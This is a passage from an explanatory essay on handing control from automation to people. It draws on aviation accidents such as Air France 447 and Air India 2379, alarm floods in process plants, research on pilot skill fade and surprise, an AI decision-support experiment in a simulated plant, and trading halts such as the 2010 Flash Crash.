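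This reading is persuasive, but it draws mostly on the official investigation, so it is not independent evidence. A single accident also cannot show how much automation had eroded the pilots' skill, and the crews of the 13 other flights used the same kind of automation and kept control. The explanation for the missing message is much firmer because it does not depend on what the pilots were thinking. The computers had detected the blocked probes, but the designers had not provided a way to tell the pilots.

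### Air India flight 2379

Shortly before the captain of flight 447 returned to the cockpit, the pilot flying said he had no control of the aircraft at all, but the recorders show the control surfaces moving as he commanded. On Air India flight 2379, from Phuket to Delhi on 4 August 2026, the controls do seem to have stopped responding for several seconds.

The flight's Airbus A320 has three hydraulic systems, which use pressurised fluid to move the control surfaces. According to the *Preliminary Report* from the AAIB, India's air accident investigator, the flight-control system detected the loss of one at 04:02:43 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 36,000 feet, and the other two at 04:02:47. The autopilot disengaged one second later, and three seconds after that a stall warning sounded for two seconds. The copilot, who was flying, tried to control the aircraft before the captain took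 over. The aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned altitude and fell to 292 feet below it. One hydraulic system came back at about 04:02:52, and the others followed within seconds.

The seat-belt signs were off. Of the 145 people on board, 24 needed medical treatment after landing, four of them for serious injuries. The movement cracked ceiling panels along the cabin and tore a toilet from its mounting.

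Telangana Today's *AI’s Phuket-Delhi plane faced multiple hydraulic failures* (2026), a news agency story, reports Airbus's initial analysis that the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll, stopped working for around 4 seconds. The first officer pushed the stick fully forward and the aircraft did not respond. Airbus's timings differ slightly from the official ones, with all three hydraulic systems failing within two seconds instead of four, and all recovered by 04:02:51.

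The investigation is still open, and the cause of the hydraulic failures is unknown. A drug test on the captain gave a "non-negative" result, which the AAIB calls a serious concern, but the preliminary findings do not link it to the loss of control.

The first officer moved the controls within seconds, which might look excellent as a take-over time, but no response could have worked until the pressure returned. A pilot in this position cannot easily tell a dead control from one that is responding too slowly, and will naturally push harder. If the stick is still fully forward when the pressure comes back, the surfaces may suddenly move a long way. Neither account says whether this happened on flight 2379.

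A display comparing each surface's commanded position with its actual position would let the pilot tell this case from that of flight 447, where the controls worked but the pilot thought they did not. It would help in a failure that lasts a minute. Four seconds is too short to read a display and choose a different response, so in such brief failures the system has to smooth the recovery. It could, for instance, limit how fast the surfaces catch up with the stick once pressure returns, much as bumpless transfer prevents a valve from jumping. The limit would have to be loose enough not to delay a pilot who needs full control. Designers in other fields can likewise ask what the operator would see and do if a valve or an exchange connection had stopped responding at the moment of the handover.

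### Alarm floods in plants

Plant operators usually have more time than pilots, but a disturbance can set off an alarm flood, in which hundreds of alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Britain's best-known alarm flood preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to bring it back to normal. One vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, overflowed into the system that burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

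Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated the explosion, found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before it, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each operator needed only 10 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, the two could have dealt with about 128 of the 275, even if they had done nothing else. They would also have had no way to know which alarms they could safely ignore, because the system did not separate the critical ones from the rest.

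Alarm guidance now sets targets for the number of alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, classes fewer than 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as clearly excessive. Milford Haven had more than twice that many. In normal operation, the guide's acceptable average is one alarm every ten minutes, and more than one a minute is too many.

Counting alarms is a useful check, but reducing the number is not enough. The crew of flight 447 had far fewer messages than the refinery operators and still could not find the cause among them. Ten alarms that all result from a hidden fault may be less useful than one that identifies it. The refinery's displays also lacked an overview of the process, which would have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving.

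One remedy is to group alarms by cause. When a pump stops, for example, the system can show the pump failure and hold back the low-flow alarms that will follow. This works only for causal links that engineers have identified in advance, and it can hide a second fault. If a downstream valve sticks at the same time, its low-flow alarm looks like another consequence of the stopped pump. The system should let operators open the held-back alarms in one step, and should display them automatically if they last longer than the pump failure can explain.

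### Asking for an acknowledgement

When one pilot gives control to another, the second confirms having it before the first lets go. In 2013 Eric Geiselman and three colleagues compared an autopilot's sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up both hands and telling a colleague to fly. They proposed that autopilots follow the same protocol as pilots. The autopilot would warn the crew before it disconnected, rather than afterwards, and a pilot would acknowledge taking control.

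Clandestino (2013), an anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, objected that autopilots disconnect promptly because one that kept flying on doubtful data could put the aircraft into an attitude from which nobody could recover. Clandestino added that an autopilot cannot give notice of a sensor failure before it happens. A forum post is weak evidence, but both points are sound. The recorded times on flight 447 support the second, since no more than a second and a half passed between the first false speed reading and the disconnection.

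Acknowledgement is possible when the system can detect its limit early and control the process safely until someone answers. Those conditions hold for a Level 3 car approaching its motorway exit. They also held for part of the time on Comair flight 3272, where an alert for unusual bank could have sounded at least 8 seconds before the autopilot disengaged. According to the official timings, the first hydraulic system on the Air India flight failed 5 seconds before the autopilot disengaged. But an A320 has two others, so a request to take over at that point would usually be a false alarm.

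The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody acknowledges the handover. A Level 3 car can stop itself, but an aircraft in flight cannot. If the autopilot waits indefinitely, it may fly on bad data until it loses control. If it disconnects anyway after a few seconds, the request for acknowledgement only gives the crew a brief warning, which is still useful but does not guarantee that anyone is ready.

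Even a prompt acknowledgement shows only that somebody has noticed the handover. On flight 447 the pilot flying announced "I have the controls" almost at once and his colleague acknowledged it, which was correct under the crew protocol. But neither knew why the autopilot had disconnected or that the stall protection had been lost too. Good human handovers include that information, so a designer who copies the protocol should also copy the briefing. In an urgent transfer the briefing may have to come after the person takes control, but it should state the cause and the first safe action before any consequences.

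### When the system's own data are bad

To state a cause, a system must first detect that its data are wrong. The A330's flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three measured speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well and switch to alternate law.

Comparing sensors in this way works well when they fail independently. Suppose each probe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of icing up on a flight through bad weather. If they do so independently, at least two fail together on about 3 flights in a million (3*p*², where *p* is 0.001). But if a tenth of the failures come from clouds that block all three at once, that rises to about 100 flights in a million, over 30 times as many. Adding a fourth probe of the same type would hardly help, because the same clouds would block it too.

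Blocked sensors can also give matching readings. In seven of the 13 earlier incidents, the crew re-engaged an autopilot before the event was over. In two of those, the autopilot accepted the command because two speeds matched, although both were wrong. European regulators later told crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with normal flight for 30 seconds. The wait filters out brief recoveries, but one of the false readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so whether the speed is plausible matters more than whether it is steady.

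A better check uses a measurement that does not share the same weakness. An aircraft's pitch and engine thrust give a rough idea of its speed without relying on the Pitot probes. In a plant, the amount of liquid in a vessel should change by the flow in minus the flow out. If 50 tonnes an hour enter and the outlet valve is shown as open, but the flow meter beyond it reads zero, either the valve position or the meter is wrong. The operator cannot always tell from such a comparison which reading is false, but has a specific question to investigate.

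The system also needs a safe setting to use while it has no reliable data. A setting that engineers have already shown to be safe for the aircraft's weight and height is a better choice than the automation's last setting, which may not be safe. When the A330's automatic thrust control disconnected, it froze the engines at their current power. On flight 447 it had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly for turbulence, so the engines were at 84% on the gauge that pilots use to set thrust, and level flight needed 95%. At that setting, the aircraft would have lost speed even without the climb.

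In principle the autopilot could have held the wings level and the nose at a safe pitch, since the sensors for both were still working. That would have given the crew time to read a message such as "airspeed unreliable" and find the procedure. This would not work for every failure. On the Air India flight, the autopilot could have calculated the right commands, but for around 4 seconds there was no hydraulic pressure to carry them out.

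## Preparing and testing people for a handover they do not expect

A clear message and a safe setting give a crew time, but people can still fail to use it well. They may have lost the skill to run the system by hand, lost track of what the system is doing, or be too startled or surprised to use what they know. Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise lasts longer and comes from events that don't match what the person expected. Each problem needs its own remedy. More hand flying, for example, does little to help a pilot who steers well but does not know where the aircraft is.

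### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that manages the route. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with different amounts of automation.

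The 16 pilots' steering and instrument reading held up well. Flying the arrival without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. Only two said they practised this kind of flying even sometimes.

The thinking that manual flight requires had suffered more. When the researchers took away the route computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked, but they were losing track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, three went below the minimum height, and six then flew the wrong heading.

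Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same split in 1971, when they trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Steering barely declined, while memory for procedures and awareness of position declined a lot. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but cannot fly on instruments after a break of more than six months.

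Nobody tested the 747 pilots before their years with automation, so the experiment cannot establish how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in their early training, but that does not show how good they were at it.

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), is less reassuring about steering. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues recorded a speed or height error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, while the larger study averaged deviations from the approach path. A pilot who is out of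 practice can have a larger average deviation without making many large errors. How much the lack of practice matters therefore depends on how precisely the person has to steer after the handover.

### Practice in plants and what it costs

Plant operators have a similar problem with advanced process control, software that adjusts many control loops together to run a unit close to its best operating point. The Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to find out whether operators lose skill while this software runs the unit. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), an interview with the group's founder, Dave Strobhar, describes the results.

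Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. The software then took over for different lengths of time. After one week the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from 60% to about 30%, and it stayed there no matter how much longer the software ran.

Strobhar expects real operators to do better than students but to follow the same pattern. Operators may lose the skill more slowly, because the students had only just learned the task and well-learned skills last longer. An operator with 20 years of manual experience might keep the skill for months. New operators who have always worked with the software switched on are more like the students, and they are the generation Bainbridge worried about.

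Some companies switch the software off for a week at a time so that operators can practise. Strobhar calls this very expensive training because the plant earns less while the software is off. If skill halves within two weeks, a plant would need a practice week after every two weeks of automatic running and would lose a third of the software's benefit. An hour of practice in each 12-hour shift, which is closer to what Strobhar suggests, would lose a twelfth. Nobody has measured whether an hour is enough. The center plans to study cheaper substitutes, including simulators, short exercises operators can do while the software runs, and better displays.

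Airlines can practise with less disruption, since an aircraft flown by hand in good weather still reaches its destination. Some encourage their pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally, according to Inside Science. This alone mostly exercises steering, the skill the 747 pilots had retained best. To practise the thinking too, pilots would have to switch off the route computer, or at least work out each step themselves before looking at the computer's answer.

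### Losing track of the process

Automation gives people time to think ahead, but they don't always use it for that. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots what they were thinking about. With the route computer on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), though with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

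The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes recovery from a failure worse. The name comes from the saying that the taller the tree, the further it falls. The best support comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, then correlated those ranks with performance. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation failed. Recovery suffered most when the automation went beyond presenting information and began to choose actions.

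The evidence on recovery is thinner than the evidence on routine work. Only nine of the experiments measured recovery, and more automation clearly went with worse recovery in just five of them. The ranks also show the direction of the effect but not its size. Critics question whether the effect appears at all among professionals doing realistic work. Fourteen of the experiments used students and only three used experts. The experts showed no obvious difference, but three experiments are too few to settle the matter.

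Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, measured the size of the effect in a simulated chemical process at Idaho National Laboratory. Participants had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and concentrations, within limits. They worked with four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** they did everything themselves.
- **Intermediate:** the software proposed actions and they approved or ignored them.
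- **Adaptable:** they chose which parts of the process to hand to the software.
- **Automatic:** the software ran everything unless they stepped in.

In the first experiment, 101 psychology students had an hour each, and many lost control of the process and never regained it. Le Blanc and colleagues found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable levels, which may only mean that the task was too hard. For the second experiment they simplified the controls and recruited 16 laboratory employees, who spent ten hours each on the task. Nobody could start the scored trials before running the process for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. The table gives the average number of seconds for which something was out of range:

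| Level of automation | In the minute after a routine change | In the minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The two columns show that better routine control went with poorer recovery, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Adaptable automation gave good routine control but poor recovery, although the researchers had hoped it would avoid this trade-off.

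Despite these figures, automatic control would easily have the lower total time out of range in a real plant. In the experiment, it reduced that time by 19 seconds over the three minutes around each routine change and increased it by 11 seconds after each fault, compared with manual control. Faults were as frequent as routine changes in the experiment, but they are far rarer in practice. The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on the seconds after a fault being more dangerous than those around a routine change. There was some sign of this, since safety shutdowns followed 13% of faults under automatic control and 6% under manual control.

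It is less clear that lost awareness caused the slow recovery. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each scenario and asked participants what was out of range. The average score was 6.92 out of 7, and it was slightly lower under manual control than at the other levels. On questions about recent events, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under automatic control. Differences this small can hardly explain a recovery that took almost three times as long. Part of the delay may have been mechanical, because participants under automatic control had to override the faulty pump before adjusting it, while those under manual control only had to adjust it. A designer can shorten the override step without changing how much the automation does.

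Practice with faults also helped. Averaged over all four levels, time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of scored trials to 8.1 on the fourth, and participants were still improving when the experiment ended.

### What surprise does to a practised procedure

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator. All had just practised the recovery. In one run, they knew a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and they would now be judging illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, the experimenters asked them to look down at a sickness scale beside the throttles and then triggered the stall. The order of the two runs varied between pilots.

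The researchers checked four parts of the recovery, including whether the pilot lowered the nose first and whether they avoided setting off the stall warning again. When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots got fewer parts right, including five who got three fewer, and nobody did better. All 20 pilots still recovered the aircraft without exceeding a critical safety limit.

Landman and colleagues' explanation is that people interpret what they see through a mental "frame" of the situation. A pilot who thinks the task is to judge an illusion has to notice that this frame no longer fits, find a better one, and then recall the right procedure. This takes effort even without fear. The pilots' heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both runs, and they reported similar anxiety in each.

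The surprised pilots had also been looking away from their instruments, so distraction may explain some of the difference. Their practice had been short, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that full training might make pilots more resistant.

Reports from real flights suggest that surprise is associated with fatigue, workload and loss of control. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* examines 38,655 confidential incident reports made to NASA between 2012 and 2022, of which 2,642 (6.8%) contained words for startle or surprise. The odds that a report listed fatigue as a factor were 1.86 times as high in this group as in the rest, and the odds for workload were 1.60 times as high. Loss of control was 2.4 times as common.

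The researchers conclude that fatigue and high workload make startle more likely and more severe. This is plausible, but the reports can't establish it. Losing control of an aircraft is surprising in itself, and tired pilots may be more inclined to write that an event surprised them. People also file reports mainly when something has gone wrong, so 6.8% is not the share of all flights on which surprise occurs.

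### Training for events nobody can list

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, argues that airlines cannot write a procedure for every abnormal event in a complex aircraft. An aircraft with 100 possible single failures has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, and no crew can rehearse them all. Training therefore has to teach principles that pilots can apply to failures they have never seen.

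A Dutch simulator experiment tested one way to prepare pilots for failures they do not expect. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a type of light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Half repeated each failure several times and knew in advance what would happen. The other half met the failures in mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and had to work out what had failed.

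All 20 then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost power on take-off and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots given varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten given predictable practice. The varied group had taken longer to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the methods by performance in training would have chosen the worse one.

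The varied group did no better in a separate test with a faulty speed indicator. It had apparently learned how the aircraft behaves when its engines pull unequally, rather than how to handle surprises in general. Varied practice needed no extra time in the simulator, but the test came soon after the training, so nobody knows how long the advantage would last.

Another approach trains pilots to manage their own reaction to startle and surprise. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) describes a technique from research that EASA funded at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM. Its steps come from the procedure for recovering an upset aircraft. In "unload", pilots breathe, relax their muscles and check on each other. In "roll", they say aloud what they see, hear and feel. In "power", they look ahead and question their assumptions.

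In a study of forty KLM pilots, classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone, and it fitted into the airline's existing refresher training. The pilots became better at gathering information and assessing the situation after an unexpected event. The technique tells pilots to do this, so the result shows that they learned it but not whether they would fly more safely.

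Airline pilots already use a similar technique, the "Reset Method", on real flights. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 of them in *Recovery from startle and surprise*. Overall, the pilots felt better prepared and less stressed because of the method. But some had not used it when they felt an urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to use in emergencies that left little time. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox, because the method is hardest to use when it would help most. They suggest a shorter, simpler version.

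The survey records opinions, and people can judge their own handovers poorly, as the drivers in the experiment by Favaro's group did. These techniques also take time. A pilot with a second or two to react to an autopilot failure on approach cannot stop to take a breath and talk, while a plant operator with 10 minutes could do both and lose very little.

### Testing without giving the answer away

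In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active 747 pilots on emergencies they knew from training. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they had in drills. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors. An airline that ran only the standard drill would have concluded that its crews were ready. Landman and colleagues note as a weakness that the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

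A tester therefore has to conceal what will fail and when, and if possible that the session is about failures. Landman and colleagues did this by giving participants a false account of the experiment, with an ethics committee's approval. Afterwards, the tester should ask people whether they saw the failure coming and separately analyse the results of those who did. As in driving experiments, the tester should also analyse each person's first failure separately, because later ones are less surprising.

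A tester can find out why people fail by changing one condition at a time. One group is told that the automation will fail and is fully briefed on the state of the process. Participants who still fail lack the skill. A second group gets notice but no briefing after a long spell of monitoring, so any extra errors suggest lost awareness. A third group also gets no notice, and further errors suggest surprise. The tester needs different people for each condition, or at least a varied order, because participants learn as they go.

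Small tests can expose a weakness but cannot prove that a handover is reliable. If a share *p* of all users would succeed, the chance that *n* people all succeed is *pⁿ*. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of users would cope, a tester needs 29 people to succeed without a single failure, and to show the same for 99% of users, the tester needs 299. The cockpit experiments described here that used unexpected events tested 16 to 40 pilots. A company that needs 99% reliability will have to combine surprise tests with operating records and a fallback that does not depend on the person.

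The participants should also resemble the people who will do the job. In one A320 simulator experiment with 16 pilots, test pilots reacted to unreliable airspeed after 23 seconds on average, while airline pilots took 43.

### What to measure besides reaction time

A person can notice a failure at once and still handle it badly. Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots three instrument failures after secretly disabling the alerts that would have announced them:

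| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Strayed from the assigned height or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A test that scored only noticing and diagnosis would rate the pilots excellent on the airspeed failure, which resembles the one on Air France flight 447. Yet all but one flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better, perhaps because the airlines rehearse the same few failures.

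A useful test therefore records when the person notices the problem, whether they compare the suspect reading with another source, when they take the first correct action, and how far the process strays before it is stable again. Pilots, like drivers, tend to make more errors when they respond faster. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1* applies this to the decision to abandon a take-off. The standard performance figures come mainly from engine failures, which pilots rehearse often. A burst tyre at high speed can produce sensations a pilot has never felt, and it calls for a harder decision.

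Some errors appear only when the test continues past the handover. In *Startle Update*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports on simulator tests by MAN4GEN, a European research group. As crews abandoned an approach, part of the autopilot stopped working and they had to fly by hand. Birds then struck the engines. The researchers had expected the crews to cope easily. In the Boeing 747 version, 67% of crews chose the wrong engine procedure, and more than half returned to the same runway although the wind had changed. Some crews skipped checklists. Every crew landed, so a test that scored only the landing would have missed these errors.

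### AI advice in a control room

Decision support might help a person through these steps by suggesting what to do. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tried this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The AI gave advice and left control to the operator. Unlike the fixed-rule automation in the other experiments, it used a probabilistic model of how the plant's variables and the operator's actions affect each other.

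The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, they dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty. One group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, and another had paper procedures and alarms sorted by priority. The remaining groups had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also had the AI.

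Sorting the alarms clearly helped. People with unsorted alarms reacted more slowly, opened more displays than they needed and sometimes began with the wrong procedure. The observations about the AI are more mixed. Many participants ignored its suggestions and followed the ordinary procedures on the screen. Some turned to it only when they saw they had no time to read a whole procedure. Several did not notice its suggestion at first, and others skipped a crucial step while following it. Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the procedure sometimes found that the two seemed to conflict, and then stopped using the AI.

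These are the researchers' notes on what people did. They include no statistical comparison of the groups, so they don't show whether the AI improved the outcome. An hour of training is also very little time to learn when to trust an adviser. But designers can fix the conflict between two sources of advice beforehand, by having the AI point to the relevant step of the approved procedure and use its wording.

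In the hardest scenario, all the participants also ignored a human supervisor who told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone while other alarms were sounding. The same advice from an AI will probably fail too unless the system also quietens the less important alarms.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure awareness without disturbing it. The researchers questioned participants while the plant kept running, and some found this intrusive when they were short of time. Most participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but those with the AI could get it as early as the second, because the AI's suggestions came sooner. A difference in their answers could therefore reflect when they were asked. Pausing the simulation, as Le Blanc and colleagues did, avoids questioning people while they work but gives them a rest they would not get in a real emergency.

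Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI offer suggestions only when the operator asks, so that operators rely on their own judgement first. This would keep operators in practice, and it suits faults that leave several minutes to think. When a fault develops faster, a surprised operator may not think to ask. A designer could have the AI withhold suggestions while there is time to spare, then offer them unprompted once the remaining time approaches what the operator needs to act. No published study has tested either version against a failure that the operator did not expect.

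## Halting automated trading instead of handing it over

Training can make people quicker and steadier at taking over from a trading program, but it cannot make them as fast as the program. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US broker, made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. A person entering one order every two seconds would have managed 1,350 in that time. When US share prices collapsed for a few minutes on 6 May 2010, some firms whose programs had stopped went back to manual trading. Trading volume had risen nearly tenfold, and these firms could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded.

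Markets therefore stop trading first and ask people to decide afterwards. Traders and risk managers then have to work out whether the prices are real, what the firm holds and whether to start again, and a few extra minutes help with all three. A halt is not quite a safe state, though, because the value of the firm's holdings keeps changing. The programs in the two main cases, the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital, followed fixed rules.

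### Limits, price bands and circuit breakers

Either the firm that runs a program or the market it trades on can impose a halt:

| Kind of halt | What sets it off | What stops | For how long | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's automatic pause | Prices, losses or holdings pass a limit the firm has set | One program or trading group | No fixed time | The firm's traders and risk managers |
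| Kill switch | Usually a person at the firm | All the program's orders | No fixed time | The firm |
| Exchange's brief pause | Standing orders are about to push the price too far at once | One futures contract | 5 seconds in May 2010 | Nobody: trading restarts by itself |
| Price band | A quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | One stock, on every US exchange | 5 minutes | The exchange that lists the stock, through an auction |
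| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day | All US stocks | 15 minutes | Nobody: the rules fix the time |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | All US stocks | The rest of the day | Nobody: trading resumes the next day |

Firms choose their own limits, but US brokers must have some. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its market access rule in 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a broker's controls must block orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors, such as duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. These controls act before an order leaves the firm, whereas a person presses a kill switch in response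 to orders that have already gone out.

The brief exchange pause in the table is the one used by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a market for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) says the CME paused trading if the next round of these orders would have moved the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, the range was 6 points either way, or about half a per cent.

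Price bands apply to single stocks. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current bands, called "limit up-limit down" after their upper and lower edges. Each band is set around a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Stocks above $3 may not trade more than 5% above or below the reference price if they are in a major index, or more than 10% for most others. The band is 20% for stocks between $0.75 and $3, and wider for cheaper ones. Some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

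Suppose a large company's reference price is $25, so trades must stay between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. Unless buyers take those shares or sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction, which sets one price for all the orders it collects. Moise (2023) explains that the 15 seconds give a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers time to pass, while the five-minute pause lets the price move to a new level when there is good reason. In 2025 US stocks entered 97,195 limit states, and only 11% of them led to a pause, or about 43 pauses on an average day.

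The band moves with the market, so it pauses trading only when a price falls fast. If a price falls steadily by *r* per cent a minute, the average over the last five minutes is about 2.5*r* per cent above the current price. A 5% band therefore pauses trading in a stock that is falling by roughly 2% a minute. At 1% a minute, the stock could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

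The market-wide circuit breaker covers slower falls because it measures the S&P 500 against the previous day's close. Only a 20% fall stops trading at or after 3:25 p.m., according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Futures and other derivatives have no equivalent market-wide breaker, although Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that at least some futures exchanges halt trading when the stock market does.

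An exchange can also slow trading without suspending it. When a stock's price moves sharply, Deutsche Börse switches the stock from continuous trading to an auction, according to its spokesperson in Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure*. Investors can still enter orders, but being a thousandth of a second faster no longer helps.

People have a larger role in halting stocks during night trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for these hours, generally from 20% below the lower to 20% above the higher of two prices from earlier that day. A stock that closes at $25 and trades at $24 in the evening can move between $19.20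 and $30 overnight. If a stock reaches the edge of its band, the listing exchange decides whether to halt it, as there is no automatic pause. A halted stock stays closed for the rest of the night.

Keeping a stock halted until morning is a sensible fallback when few people are at work, since an auction at 3 a.m. might attract hardly any buyers, but it leaves shareholders unable to sell in the meantime. Few investors will face this at first, because night trading on existing private platforms is only about 0.9% of US share volume. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports, however, that this trading more than quadrupled in a year.

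### The Flash Crash

Regulators introduced the bands on single stocks because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a brief pause appeared to help one market recover while firms' own pauses damaged another. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

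Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. A person had chosen the program and set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

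The setting was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and their combined holdings rose by only about 200. For that volume, the 9% rule required the algorithm to sell some 2,400 more contracts, about twelve times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed.

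By then the E-mini had fallen about 3% in four minutes, and it lost another 1.7% in those last 15 seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the CME's automatic pause stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The five-second pause was long enough for programs to reset and new offers to buy to arrive, but too short for a risk manager to find out what was happening. It halted automated trading without handing control to people. The sell algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its total after the pause, while the market was rising. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. Buyers had been too scarce for a few minutes, and the pause gave them time to return.

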